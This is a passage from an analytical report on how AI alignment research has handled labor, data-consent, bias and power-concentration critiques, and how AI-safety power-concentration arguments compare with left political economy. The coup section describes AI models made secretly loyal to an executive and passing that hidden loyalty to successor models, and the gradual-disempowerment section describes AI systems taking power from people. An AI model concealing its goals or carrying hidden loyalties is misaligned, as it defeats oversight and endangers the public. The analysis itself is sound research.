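None of the eight categories covers labor or the origin of training data. The nearest measure is a keyword search for copyright, including terms such as "dataset licensing" and "data attribution", which found about five papers after adjusting for each institution's share of the authors. Strauss and colleagues also found only four papers on moderation and filtering. The Kenyan labelers Perrigo described were helping to build such a filter, so these institutions have published very little about the kind of system involved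 in the best-known labor case.

### What alignment papers say about raters

Alignment researchers have long written about the people who rate answers, usually as a source of error. A 2023 list of RLHF's limits by Casper and colleagues is an example of this older approach. As Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues summarize it, the list divides technical problems into those of collecting human feedback, training the reward model and training the chatbot. It also separates problems that researchers could solve within RLHF from those that require an alternative.

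The suggested remedies for problems with human feedback include giving raters AI assistance, asking them for more detailed feedback, and having them judge each step of a model's reasoning. These would change raters' tasks but not their contracts. The summary deliberately covers only technical problems, so it does not show that Casper and colleagues ignored pay or working conditions.

More recent papers focus more on the raters' circumstances. Two papers from 2026, one by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk on strain and one by Arzberger and colleagues on raters' backgrounds, consider raters' histories, moods and limits.

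This research falls short of studying the labor critique. Neither paper tested whether pay or working conditions change ratings. The experiment by Laux and colleagues did vary pay, but it was not about chatbots. All of this work is closest to the instrumental version of the critique and barely addresses what laboratories owe their raters.

There is even less evidence that any laboratory has acted on the labor critique. The closest case in an alignment dataset is *HelpSteer3-Preference*, where one vendor let its raters appeal against bad reviews. This protected raters, but it was the vendor's own policy, and nothing suggests that criticism of labor practices led to it.

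### What companies disclose about data labor

Labor comes closest to having its own score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have published since 2023. Earlier editions had a separate group of indicators for data labor, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* cites the wages developers pay for this work as an example of what the index covers. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues merged that group into a broader one on how companies acquire data.

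Three of the 100 indicators now concern data that people produce for a model. A company has to name its five largest sources of this data, disclose the instructions it gave for producing it, and explain how it compensates the workers, where they are and what protections they have. The last indicator covers most of what a labor critic would want to know, but it is worth only one point.

Two of the 13 companies, Midjourney and Mistral, earned none of the 34 points for "upstream" matters, which include data, labor and computing, so they earned nothing for labor. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three upstream points each. Even if those points were all for labor, the companies would have disclosed almost nothing about their text or computing. IBM must have earned all 34, since it could reach its total of 95 only with the highest score in every part of the index.

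According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies were generally more open about their models than about how they made them. On average, they earned 46% of the points for the model itself, which include tests of its abilities and risks, and 27% of the upstream points, which cover how the model was made. Companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many upstream points as the others. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% a year earlier.

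The index measures disclosure, not working conditions. A company that disclosed paying its raters $1.32 an hour could earn the point, while one that paid them well but kept it secret would not. Companies can also improve their scores by stating that they use no data labor, as several did in 2024.

Still, the index turned part of the labor critique into a question that every large developer has to answer or visibly avoid, which most alignment papers have not done. That counts as studying the critique, although the index comes from transparency researchers rather than an alignment team.

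### Whose text?

Alignment researchers have taken up the data-colonialism critique the least. Mohamed et al. and Varshney both brought decolonial arguments to them, but these were mainly about whose values a model should follow rather than whose text it learns from.

A few researchers outside alignment have gone further. Te Hiku Media asked permission before collecting Māori speech and built its models on the community's terms. If an alignment laboratory did the same, it would be the highest grade of uptake. The transparency index covers how websites can opt out of companies' web crawlers, what companies pay for licensed data, and how they tell users that their chats may become training material. This is useful to individuals and publishers, but the index has no indicator for whether a community gave or refused permission as a group.

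Companies have started to pay for some text, including through licenses with news publishers. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit. These payments change how companies obtain data, but they more likely result from lawsuits and commercial negotiation than from anything alignment researchers wrote. They go to people with rights that a court would recognize, and tribes often lack such rights.

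### Whose values?

Alignment researchers have been more willing to study the concentration critique, at least the part about whose values a model follows. Researchers working on pluralistic alignment try to represent people who disagree instead of training a model on their average preference. In jury learning, for example, a model keeps different evaluators' judgments separate so that a developer can choose whose views count for a decision. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that people with opposing views might accept and revises them after criticism. The experimental constitution that drew on the views of about 1,000 Americans is another example.

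These projects count as "studied" because researchers built and tested ways for outsiders to contribute. But whoever runs the system still chooses the jury, writes the question and decides whether to use the answer. A company could therefore represent many viewpoints in its model and still be the only organization able to change it.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, addresses the question of authority more directly. He starts from a standard problem in economics, in which one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) who may have different aims or know things the principal does not. When the agent is an AI system, misalignment can arise because the system's formal objective is a poor substitute for the real one, because people cannot see or check what the system does, or because the principals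 want different things.

Software that screens applicants for apartments may do exactly what landlords want and explain every decision to them, yet still be badly misaligned with what the tenants need. LaCroix therefore thinks it makes no sense to call such a system aligned without saying for whom. He argues that the useful question is whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". He concludes that institutions have to manage these conflicts continually, through measures such as audits, public consultation and ways for affected people to contest decisions.

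His paper includes all three critiques of production. He mentions underpaid labor and data taken without consent, and argues that larger models concentrate expertise and computing in fewer institutions, which makes it harder for everyone else to challenge them. Concentration is part of his main argument, while labor and data extraction are mostly background. He does not propose a measure for any of the three.

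He distrusts measures because scoring how well a system serves a complicated goal would require a formal version of that goal, and researchers who had a reliable one could simply train the system on it. This is a reasonable objection to a single score for alignment, but a weak reason not to measure working conditions, since researchers can record wages, unpaid waiting and account closures without first settling what people value.

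LaCroix also shows how restating a labor complaint in the language of alignment can change it. In his account, data workers are among the stakeholders whose values a system may neglect. A company could respond by training a model that follows its raters' wishes perfectly while leaving their pay and contracts unchanged.

LaCroix, a philosopher, presented the paper at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, one of the three specialized venues in Roytburg and Miller's sample. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also write about alignment partly from outside the field. Anyone who counts such critics as alignment researchers will find much more uptake than someone who counts only people who train models. AI safety researchers have their own work on power concentration, but much of it starts from the danger of coups rather than the political economy of monopoly.

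### Grades for the four critiques

In the table, "thin" marks a grade based on a handful of papers or on the lack of a known example. Neither of the two large counts covered labor, data extraction or concentration separately, so a few overlooked papers could change several of these grades.

| Critique | Mentioned | Studied | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs | Yes, widely | Yes, with definitions, datasets and scores | Yes, as in InstructGPT's instructions to labelers. Whether companies still do as much is unclear (thin) |
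| Labor | Yes | Partly. A few papers examine raters' circumstances, mainly to improve the data (thin) | No clear case of a laboratory changing its terms because of the critique (thin) |
| Data colonialism | Yes, mostly in papers about values (thin) | Barely. The index asks about data sources, but not about a community's permission (thin) | No clear case in alignment research. Lawsuits and licenses have changed some practices (thin) |
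| Concentration | Yes | Yes for whose values a model represents, much less for who has authority over it | Trials of public input, but no known case of a major developer binding itself to rules that outsiders can change (thin) |

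## Why did critiques of production find so little place in alignment agendas?

Method and priorities explain most of the gap. Alignment researchers favor problems they can measure and fix by changing a model, and many researchers and funders in AI safety rank problems by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe. Conflicts of interest probably reinforce both tendencies, but apart from a few documented disputes, the evidence for their influence is mostly a correlation between who funds research and what researchers study.

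Any explanation has to account for why alignment researchers took up critiques of bias but gave little attention to critiques of production, even though both embarrass AI companies and both came largely from AI ethics. It also has to account for two smaller facts: researchers have worked more on whose values a model represents than on who has authority over it, and the largest companies seem to publish less about bias than they used to.

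| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Researchers without ties to AI companies study production more than company staff do, and companies obstruct work that threatens them |
| Method | Researchers take up whatever they can score and train against, and academics do this as much as company staff |
| Priorities | Independent researchers who focus on catastrophe leave out production too |
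| Division of labor | Alignment researchers leave bias to discrimination law, just as they leave wages to labor law |
| Separate communities | Few ideas from AI ethics reach alignment research, whatever their subject |
| Refusal by critics | Critics who offer alignment researchers something to use succeed more often than those who reject the field |

### Google and Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 is the most famous evidence of a conflict of interest. Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*, helped lead Google's Ethical AI team. She and several colleagues had written a paper on the ethics of large language models, which help run search engines. Fortune (2020) reported that Google asked her to withdraw the paper.

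Gebru gave her side in an email to an internal mailing list, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She said she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. For two months, those staff only asked her for updates. Then she got a few hours' notice of a meeting, where a senior manager told her to retract the paper. Google would not tell her who had objected, and her manager could only read her the criticisms from a confidential document.

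Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave staff a different account in an email that Platformer also published. He said Google needed two weeks to review a paper, but the researchers had shared this one a day before the deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. He said the reviewers then decided that it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said she would agree on a date to leave unless Google met her conditions, which included naming everyone consulted in the review, and Dean called this a resignation.

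Gebru said Google had fired her, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A manager's email, quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, partly supports her account because it ended her employment sooner than she had proposed. The manager gave Gebru's message to the mailing list as the reason. Much of that message concerned how Google treated women and Black employees, so the paper was only part of the dispute. *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) reports that by December 4, more than 1,400 people, including nearly 600 Google employees, had signed a letter supporting her.

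The dispute shows that a company can try to stop a paper about a technology it depends on, and that a researcher who resists can lose her job. It does less to explain why bias received more attention than labor. Dean named two faults in the paper, one concerning energy use and the other bias, so Google was resisting a critique of production and also one of outputs. But he wanted the paper to acknowledge recent methods for reducing bias, which fits the idea that companies tolerate research on bias when it treats bias as an engineering problem they are already solving.

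### Does industry money choose the questions?

Whittaker (2021), a former Google employee who helped organize protests there, makes a broader version of this argument in *The Steep Cost of Capture*. She thinks recent advances in AI came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, not from scientific breakthroughs, so anyone who wants to study the technology depends on the companies that own those resources. She compares their influence with that of the US military over universities during the Cold War.

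In a passage the sociologist Casilli shared on a mailing list, Whittaker says companies also "co-opt and neutralize critique" by funding their weakest critics. They promote "fairness fixits" that present discrimination as faulty code. Engineers then become the judges of bias, and people who study race and political economy are left out of the discussion.

Whittaker's argument explains the different treatment of bias and production critiques better than the idea that companies suppress all criticism does. The argument is hard to test, though, because a company that funded fairness research sincerely would leave much the same public record as one that funded it to distract people.

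Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to measure the financial ties. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for money from 14 technology companies, including Google and OpenAI. Of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. Counting jobs, internships and graduate funding as well raised the figure to 32.

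The 58% is less striking because the rate was the same among AI professors in general, where 48 of the 83 with known funding had received such grants or awards. The companies were evidently funding AI research broadly, including work on ethics. On the wider measure, 97% of ethics researchers had a tie, compared with 88% of AI professors in general, but among 33 ethics researchers that is a difference of about three people.

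Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with tobacco companies, whose research council had spent more than $130 million by 1986. The council refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. It funded basic cancer research and the search for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Much of that research was good, and it helped the companies by occupying scientists with less threatening questions. Fairness research could help AI companies in the same way if it kept researchers from studying wages and ownership.

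Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they cannot show that technology companies intend this. The tobacco companies' motives became clear only when lawsuits forced them to release documents. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Sponsors also don't control everything researchers say. Google helped pay for the main conference on fairness and accountability in each of the three years that Abdalla and Abdalla checked. In 2026, LaCroix presented a paper there that included all three critiques of production.

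Researchers can depend on companies without taking their money. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, examined 100 papers from a leading language technology conference and found that 87 used a pretrained model. Companies had produced nearly all such models. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers and traced the companies' advantage to 2012, when researchers began to need specialized chips for the best results. They estimate that large technology firms then published 44 more papers a year at each major AI conference than they otherwise would have, while universities ranked 201st to 300th in the world published 14 fewer.

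Interviewing raters takes no chips, so a shortage of chips cannot explain why researchers don't do it, though it does give them a reason to stay on good terms with companies. Access to data is a more direct obstacle. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the companies facing possible regulation also control the data that scientists need to study their effects. Companies also control the records of raters' work, and can withhold them without censoring anyone.

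### What the companies' safety teams publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They sorted the papers into 11 research areas and considered three reasons a company might have to work on each: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and a more useful product. The largest area, with 31 papers, was improving human feedback. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend people, so it served a company's product and its reputation.

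These incentives fit the history of research on bias. An offensive chatbot can harm a company's reputation within hours, so companies had good reason to fund this research when chatbots were new. Once they had routine ways to prevent the worst answers, they had less reason to publish more. Research on raters' pay benefits companies much less. It could improve the data a little, but it could also produce an embarrassing headline, and a finding that raters deserve more money would raise costs.

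However, the companies also neglected topics unrelated to how they treat workers. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from them on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other or on controlling a model that might be working against its developer, though many safety researchers consider these topics important. The companies could therefore lack papers on labor because such research isn't useful to them, rather than because they want to hide something.

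Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to remain uninterested in "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned in order to study them. Anthropic has since published several such studies. These studies do little to make Claude more useful, so the staff's worries about catastrophe probably influenced the agenda too. Delaney and colleagues had left employees' values out of their analysis because they could not tell how those values would affect particular decisions.

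### Problems that fit a benchmark

According to the tractability argument, researchers should work where their skills can make a difference. An alignment researcher can retrain a model that stereotypes nurses, but no change to the model will raise the pay of a rater who earns less than the minimum wage.

This explanation accounts especially well for the uneven treatment of the concentration critique. Representing more viewpoints and sharing authority could both be awkward for a company, but researchers can build only the first into a model and test it there.

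Wages are easier to measure than bias, since a payslip has an exact number on it, but measurement alone does not bring a problem into alignment research. A wage score is not connected to anything a researcher can train, which is why an index such as Fairwork's can influence an outsourcing firm without entering an alignment paper.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) provides the best recent evidence on researchers' preferences. The study surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17, asking why the field does so little research with human participants. One industry researcher described an "obsession with a single metric", even when the number was arbitrary. A doctoral student said their adviser only wanted better benchmark results, so the student tried to slip in other concerns while keeping the work looking like an ordinary AI thesis.

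Cost has a similar effect. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost $300,000. Survey respondents rated lack of time as the greatest barrier to research with people, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Harm to their careers scored 0.9. That score would probably be higher if fear of employers were the main obstacle, although only a few respondents worked in industry and the question was not about criticizing companies.

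Bo and colleagues did not ask about wages, data ownership or monopoly. Their results are relevant to the labor critique only because studying raters means studying people. They recruited mainly from a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so they probably missed those least interested in such work.

Academics seem to share the preference for scores. In the sample of language technology papers, Aitken and colleagues counted 36 claims of a new best result among 50 papers by academics and 33 among 44 papers with an author from industry. Only three of the 100 papers were about ethics, two of them by academics. These were not alignment papers, but they suggest that researchers who move from a company to a university still prefer the same kinds of problems.

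The tractability argument is weaker as a defense. Researchers at AI laboratories often help write the rating guide, and may help choose the vendor and set the time raters have for each task. These ordinary research decisions could improve working conditions. Tractability also doesn't seem to explain the apparent decline in companies' research on bias, because bias is as easy to score as it ever was. Incentives or changing priorities fit that decline better.

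### Scale and neglectedness

Much of AI safety's early money came from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its members often compare problems by their scale, how tractable they are and how neglected they are. In one common version, the three factors multiply to give the good done by an extra dollar:

good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

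The three fractions represent scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness is higher for problems that receive little funding. An extra $1 million increases spending by 10% on a problem that already receives $10 million, but by only 0.1% on one that receives $1 billion.

By this measure, data work would do well on neglectedness, since almost no alignment money goes to it, but poorly on scale. Suppose a grant reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, it would save an expected 8,000 lives, and far more if the funder also counted future generations. Few projects on raters' pay could match that. But nobody can check whether a particular grant reduced the risk by one in a million, by one in a billion or at all, whereas a funder can check payslips to see whether raters got a raise. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how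 much a funder trusts estimates of reduced extinction risk.

Ranking causes by importance also does not rebut the intrinsic version of the labor critique. A charity that decides malaria is the most important problem still has to pay its cleaners properly. Likewise, an alignment team that spent its whole research budget on preventing catastrophe would still owe decent terms to the people who rate its model's answers.

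The emphasis on catastrophe affects how researchers define their field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that AI safety is research to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. They argue that this view conflicts with how people in the field talk about their work, which often concerns catastrophic risks from future systems. Even the simple view would leave out much of the labor critique. A worker in Nairobi who developed insomnia from labeling descriptions of abuse was harmed by the work of making an AI system, before the system did anything.

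In a survey by Bo and colleagues, researchers in technical fields rated studies of people about 0.42 points more useful than methods without human participants when the problem was high-risk and already existed. For future high-risk problems, such as human extinction, the survey's estimates imply an advantage of about 0.09 points. This suggests that researchers who work on distant risks see less use for evidence from people alive today, including raters.

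### Who funds AI safety?

Philanthropists funded these priorities heavily. For years, the biggest private funder of AI safety was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried also started the FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange collapsed that November. Governments have since become major funders too, and often choose similar topics. Bo and colleagues cite the Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, and an OpenAI grant program as examples of funding aimed mainly at technical work.

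A funder's opinion of what matters seems to predict its grants better than the source of its wealth does. Money from technology fortunes could bias the field in favor of the industry even when no AI company is involved, but the fortune of eBay's founder also supports Data Workers United.

Here too, the correlation between grants and research topics doesn't show which caused the other. Grants may have led researchers to worry about catastrophe, or researchers who already worried about it may have applied for the grants. Both probably happened. A list of grants and papers can't separate the two effects, but a history of who changed topic after receiving money would help.

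### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics say the focus on catastrophe draws attention away from production. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru and three co-authors from the paper Google had asked her to withdraw replied that the call directed attention to imaginary dangers and away from harms already happening, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power.

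The distraction argument holds that journalists and politicians have limited attention. On this view, talk of extinction flatters AI companies by making their products sound enormously powerful. It also places the danger in the future, which lets the companies avoid questions about what they are doing now. A company could therefore prefer a debate about superintelligence to one about workers' pay.

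The main reply is that the argument treats attention as fixed. Alarm about one risk can make people more interested in the whole subject, as a plane crash can lead to questions about pilots' working hours. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

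Their experiments are good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about the public. They are less informative about research, where a doctoral student has one thesis to write and a grant committee has one budget. Over a few years, a laboratory that hires ten people to study deception has ten fewer salaries for other topics. Total funding can still grow over a longer period, and in AI safety it has grown a great deal. The distraction argument holds for research only if that money would have gone to studying production had nobody worried about extinction. That seems unlikely, since few academics without safety funding combine machine learning with research on wages.

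### Leaving wages to labor law

A more modest defense is that different people should solve different problems. Labor inspectors can enforce a minimum wage and competition authorities can break up a monopoly without help from people who train reward models. This argument is sensible but limited.

The fact that other institutions handle labor problems doesn't explain why alignment agendas gave those problems so little place. Discrimination in hiring and lending is also illegal, and lawyers, regulators and courts deal with it, yet alignment researchers still measured bias and tried to reduce it. The InstructGPT paper even reports a survey that asked labelers whether their pay was fair, which would have been a strange question for researchers who believed pay was somebody else's business.

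The defense also assumes that other institutions can protect raters, which is doubtful when the raters are contractors or live outside the client's country. The team that wrote a confusing rating guide could quickly decide whether a rater may question it without losing her account, but a labor inspector is unlikely to rule on that.

### Two communities, and critics who refuse

AI safety developed partly outside universities, through its own online forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions. A student could join a campus reading group, find a job at a laboratory and still get most of her ideas about AI's dangers from the same few sites. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that the field escaped academia's baggage this way but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. Bo and colleagues cite work by Shazeda Ahmed and others arguing that close ties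 to effective altruism made the field ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders.

Despite this separation, critiques of bias spread from AI ethics to alignment papers within a few years, and some alignment researchers mention critiques of labor. The separation seems to limit researchers' skills rather than their awareness. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than any other group and were less sure than sociotechnical researchers how to do research with people. An alignment researcher might know that raters work under pressure but not know how to run an interview study about it.

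Others see a deeper obstacle in computer science itself. In an introduction quoted by Tech Policy Press, the editors of a journal issue that included Ahmed's research wrote that what the field can publish seems "constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". That is too strong for AI as a whole, because Abdalla and Abdalla published their comparison with the tobacco industry at a conference of two of the main computing associations. It may be closer to the truth for company researchers, who need permission to publish.

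Some critics never wanted alignment researchers to adopt their ideas. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the race to build artificial general intelligence draws on ideologies with roots in eugenics. They want researchers to stop trying to build one system that can do everything and to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly. On this view, a laboratory pursuing general intelligence should abandon the project, even if paying its raters well would improve it.

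Refusal can explain why these critics have not offered alignment researchers a list of reforms, but not why the people who did offer one have had so little effect. Mohamed and colleagues, Varshney, and Kinyua all proposed reforms that would let the laboratories keep building AI, yet no major laboratory is known to have changed its practice as a result.

### Cases that separate the explanations

Independent nonprofits are the best test of whether employment by an AI company explains the gap. Delaney and colleagues worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, when they drew up their 11 research areas. They used published agendas and expert advice, much of it from outside the companies, and included areas on which the companies had published nothing. None of the 11 concerns labor, the sources of data or ownership. This is partly because they looked only for technical ways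 to prevent large-scale misuse or accidents, but that choice of scope also reflects the field's priorities.

The AI Now Institute and DAIR, the institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, are also independent of the AI laboratories, and both put workers and corporate power near the center of their research. Independence therefore doesn't lead researchers to any one agenda. Independent organizations have different agendas because they disagree about what matters most, though people also choose employers who already agree with them.

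The professors whom Abdalla and Abdalla studied could provide a second test. Nineteen of the ethics researchers had received industry grants or awards, and 14 apparently had not. If money steers research away from questions of production, the 14 should have written more about labor and ownership than the 19. Abdalla and Abdalla recorded whether each professor had published on ethics, but did not compare what the two groups wrote. Their figures therefore show that the opportunity for influence is common, but not what effect it has.

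The clearest evidence of what a company will let its employees publish comes from those who criticize their own industry. In the same year that Google tried to stop Gebru's paper, Mohamed and Isaac, two employees of DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014, published *Decolonial AI*, which named the exploitation of data labelers as a continuing colonial pattern. Staff in one part of the company could evidently publish a general critique of production, even though staff in another could not get approval for a paper about the risks of a technology the company was putting into its products.

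This comparison covers only two papers, so other differences could explain the result. DeepMind then had its own management and may have reviewed papers differently, and Gebru was already in conflict with her managers. Still, the contrast suggests that a company reacts more to a threat to its products than to the topic of labor or colonialism. If so, a laboratory might let its researchers write about exploitation in general but object when they name its vendor, publish its pay rates or recommend that it stop using a dataset. An alignment researcher would need to report those details to do more than mention the labor or data critique.

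## Is AI safety's worry about power concentration the same as the left's?

The two worries overlap but are not the same. AI safety researchers and left-wing critics agree that ordinary people have some power because others need their work, and that AI could weaken that power. Safety researchers mostly fear a future in which a few people, or AI systems themselves, no longer need everybody else. Left political economists study how owning productive property gives some people power over others, so they start with the power companies already have over workers, smaller firms and governments.

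Three works from early 2025 contain the main safety arguments. Each describes a different way of losing power and depends on a step that may be wrong.

### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, begins with the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. It assumes AI systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, along with robots that can do physical work. A small group with such systems would no longer have to persuade many people to help it.

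The simplest route is an openly obedient AI workforce. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during an international crisis. The head of state insists that the robots follow his orders, and nobody decides what they should do if an order is illegal. If he later sends them to close the legislature, there are no soldiers to refuse. This requires the army to make a serious mistake while many people are watching. Forethought expects close scrutiny of military systems, but thinks a war or a determined leader could override it. The mistake would not have to affect the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

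A chief executive who had replaced his researchers with AI could also tell it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would pass this loyalty on to the successor it helped design, and so on, until a secretly loyal model controlled military equipment. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their goals, though in 2025 Forethought described this deception as basic and easy to discover. It is doubtful that a hidden loyalty could survive several generations of models and every outside inspection, but it might if the company's AI were far more capable than the inspectors'.

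A third route is exclusive access to the best AI. Rising costs, government secrecy or AI that speeds up its own development could leave one project far ahead, and its leaders could keep the strongest model for themselves. They might use it to hack military robots, build weapons in secret or win elections by landslides. This argument depends on the size of the lead. Companies with similar models can check each other, and models were the least concentrated of the supply chain layers that Akimitsu measured. Forethought replies that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI does most AI research.

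Solving alignment would not prevent any of this, because a company can align a model with one person.

### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without anyone planning it. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these institutions rely on human work and thought, so they would eventually collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.

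Suppose AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Less money goes to workers, so households have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what households want. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less need to keep its citizens satisfied. The companies that gain can spend their wealth on influencing politics and culture, which makes the process harder to stop.

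In the milder version, people remain comfortable but gradually lose influence over the economy. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could end in human extinction and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

The claim that people who lose their work will also lose political power is the weakest part of the argument. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments are often afraid to cut their pensions. Qureshi raised a similar objection with Hadshar in an interview recorded in December 2025, asking why anyone would give up political rights that took decades to win. Hadshar does not expect Americans to lose the vote. She imagines elections in which biased AI systems help parties choose their candidates and voters without jobs pick whoever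 offers the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment. This could happen, but it requires voters to ignore the issue for years. The example of retired people does not settle the question either, because their countries still depend on other people's work.

According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), *Gradual Disempowerment* is one of several scenarios that assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for ten years, governments could change their tax systems while workers still had bargaining power.

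### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) builds on what economists call the resource curse. Some governments of countries that depend on oil or minerals neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from those resources and not from taxes on people's work. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to give every government and large company a similar source of income.

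The process would start in offices. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most companies would first hire fewer graduates, then use a recession as an occasion for layoffs, and later replace managers. Talented people from poor families would lose their main way to move up. Capital and control over AI would matter far more than ability, and the powerful would have little reason to spend money on schools or hospitals for people they did not need.

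Drago and Laine admit that unions, regulation and cautious managers could slow this down. They also cite economic modeling in which wages collapse as AI takes over nearly every task, though in one variant they fall sharply and later recover.

The weakest step in the comparison with oil states is the inference from a government's income to its behavior. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has saved much of the revenue for its citizens. Drago and Laine can accept this example, since they want to strengthen democratic institutions before the money arrives. But Norway still needs nurses, teachers and taxpayers, so its history cannot show how a government would treat people whose work had no value to it.

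### Five points of comparison

| Point | AI-enabled coups | Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse | Left political economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | A few executives, officials or officers | Owners of AI and governments, or AI systems that nobody controls | Companies that own computing, data and platforms, and the governments that support them |
| When the harm occurs | In the future | Mostly in the future, as present trends continue | Now, with a long history |
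| Mechanism | AI replaces the people whose help a coup requires | Competition makes human work, and then human consent, unnecessary | Ownership lets companies set terms for people with few alternatives |
| Who suffers | Almost everyone outside the group | Almost everyone | Workers and poor or colonized peoples first |
| Remedy | Limits on what AI may do, audits and shared access | Wider access to AI and stronger democratic institutions | Unions, breakups of large companies, public services and legal limits |

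The disagreement about timing reflects different views of how acceptable ordinary conditions are. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stopped improving, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration, only about a moderate kind within the range of past experience. A left critic could accept her whole forecast and reply that moderate concentration is already bad enough, since the moderators suing Meta in Nairobi found themselves powerless without any coup.

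Kulveit and colleagues make a related assumption when they call today's institutions "fairly aligned" with what people want. Their example is coffee, which consumers in rich areas can reliably buy because farmers, shippers and baristas all earn a living by supplying it. The example describes the economy from the customer's side. Markets respond to what people can pay for, so a coffee grower's wishes count for much less than those of an office worker in London. In footnotes, they acknowledge problems in the coffee trade and say they are not judging whether present systems are just. That is a reasonable limit for a paper about future risk, but a left critic would first ask whether those systems are just.

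The two sides also assign blame differently. A coup has identifiable perpetrators, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, classes power concentration as a "systemic" risk, one that no single actor intends and for which responsibility is spread widely. That description may fit falling wages across an economy, but it doesn't fit a company's purchase of a competitor or its ending of a contract with unionizing workers well, because somebody made that decision and can be asked to reverse it.

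Another difference is that Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power to AI systems, not just to other people. In that case, even the owners of AI companies would eventually lose control. Most left political economy does not allow for this possibility, because it treats machines as property. If AI systems started making most investment decisions, taking over the companies might not be enough to give people control.

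### Being needed is not enough

These arguments all assume that workers have power because others need them. Forethought warns that AI could make strikes ineffective, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage. Left-wing thinkers made a similar point long before computers. Karl Marx argued that the unemployed act as a reserve army that holds down wages, because employers could hire them in place of their current workers. An AI system that could do workers' jobs would also hold down their wages, even if their employer never bought it.

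Marx's argument also reveals a gap in the safety version. When an employer needs workers as a group but no particular one, each worker has little power. Workers gain power by organizing so that the employer has to deal with many of them at once. Hadshar describes labor as something valuable that everyone can sell and nobody can take away, but it gives little protection to a rater whose account a platform can close overnight.

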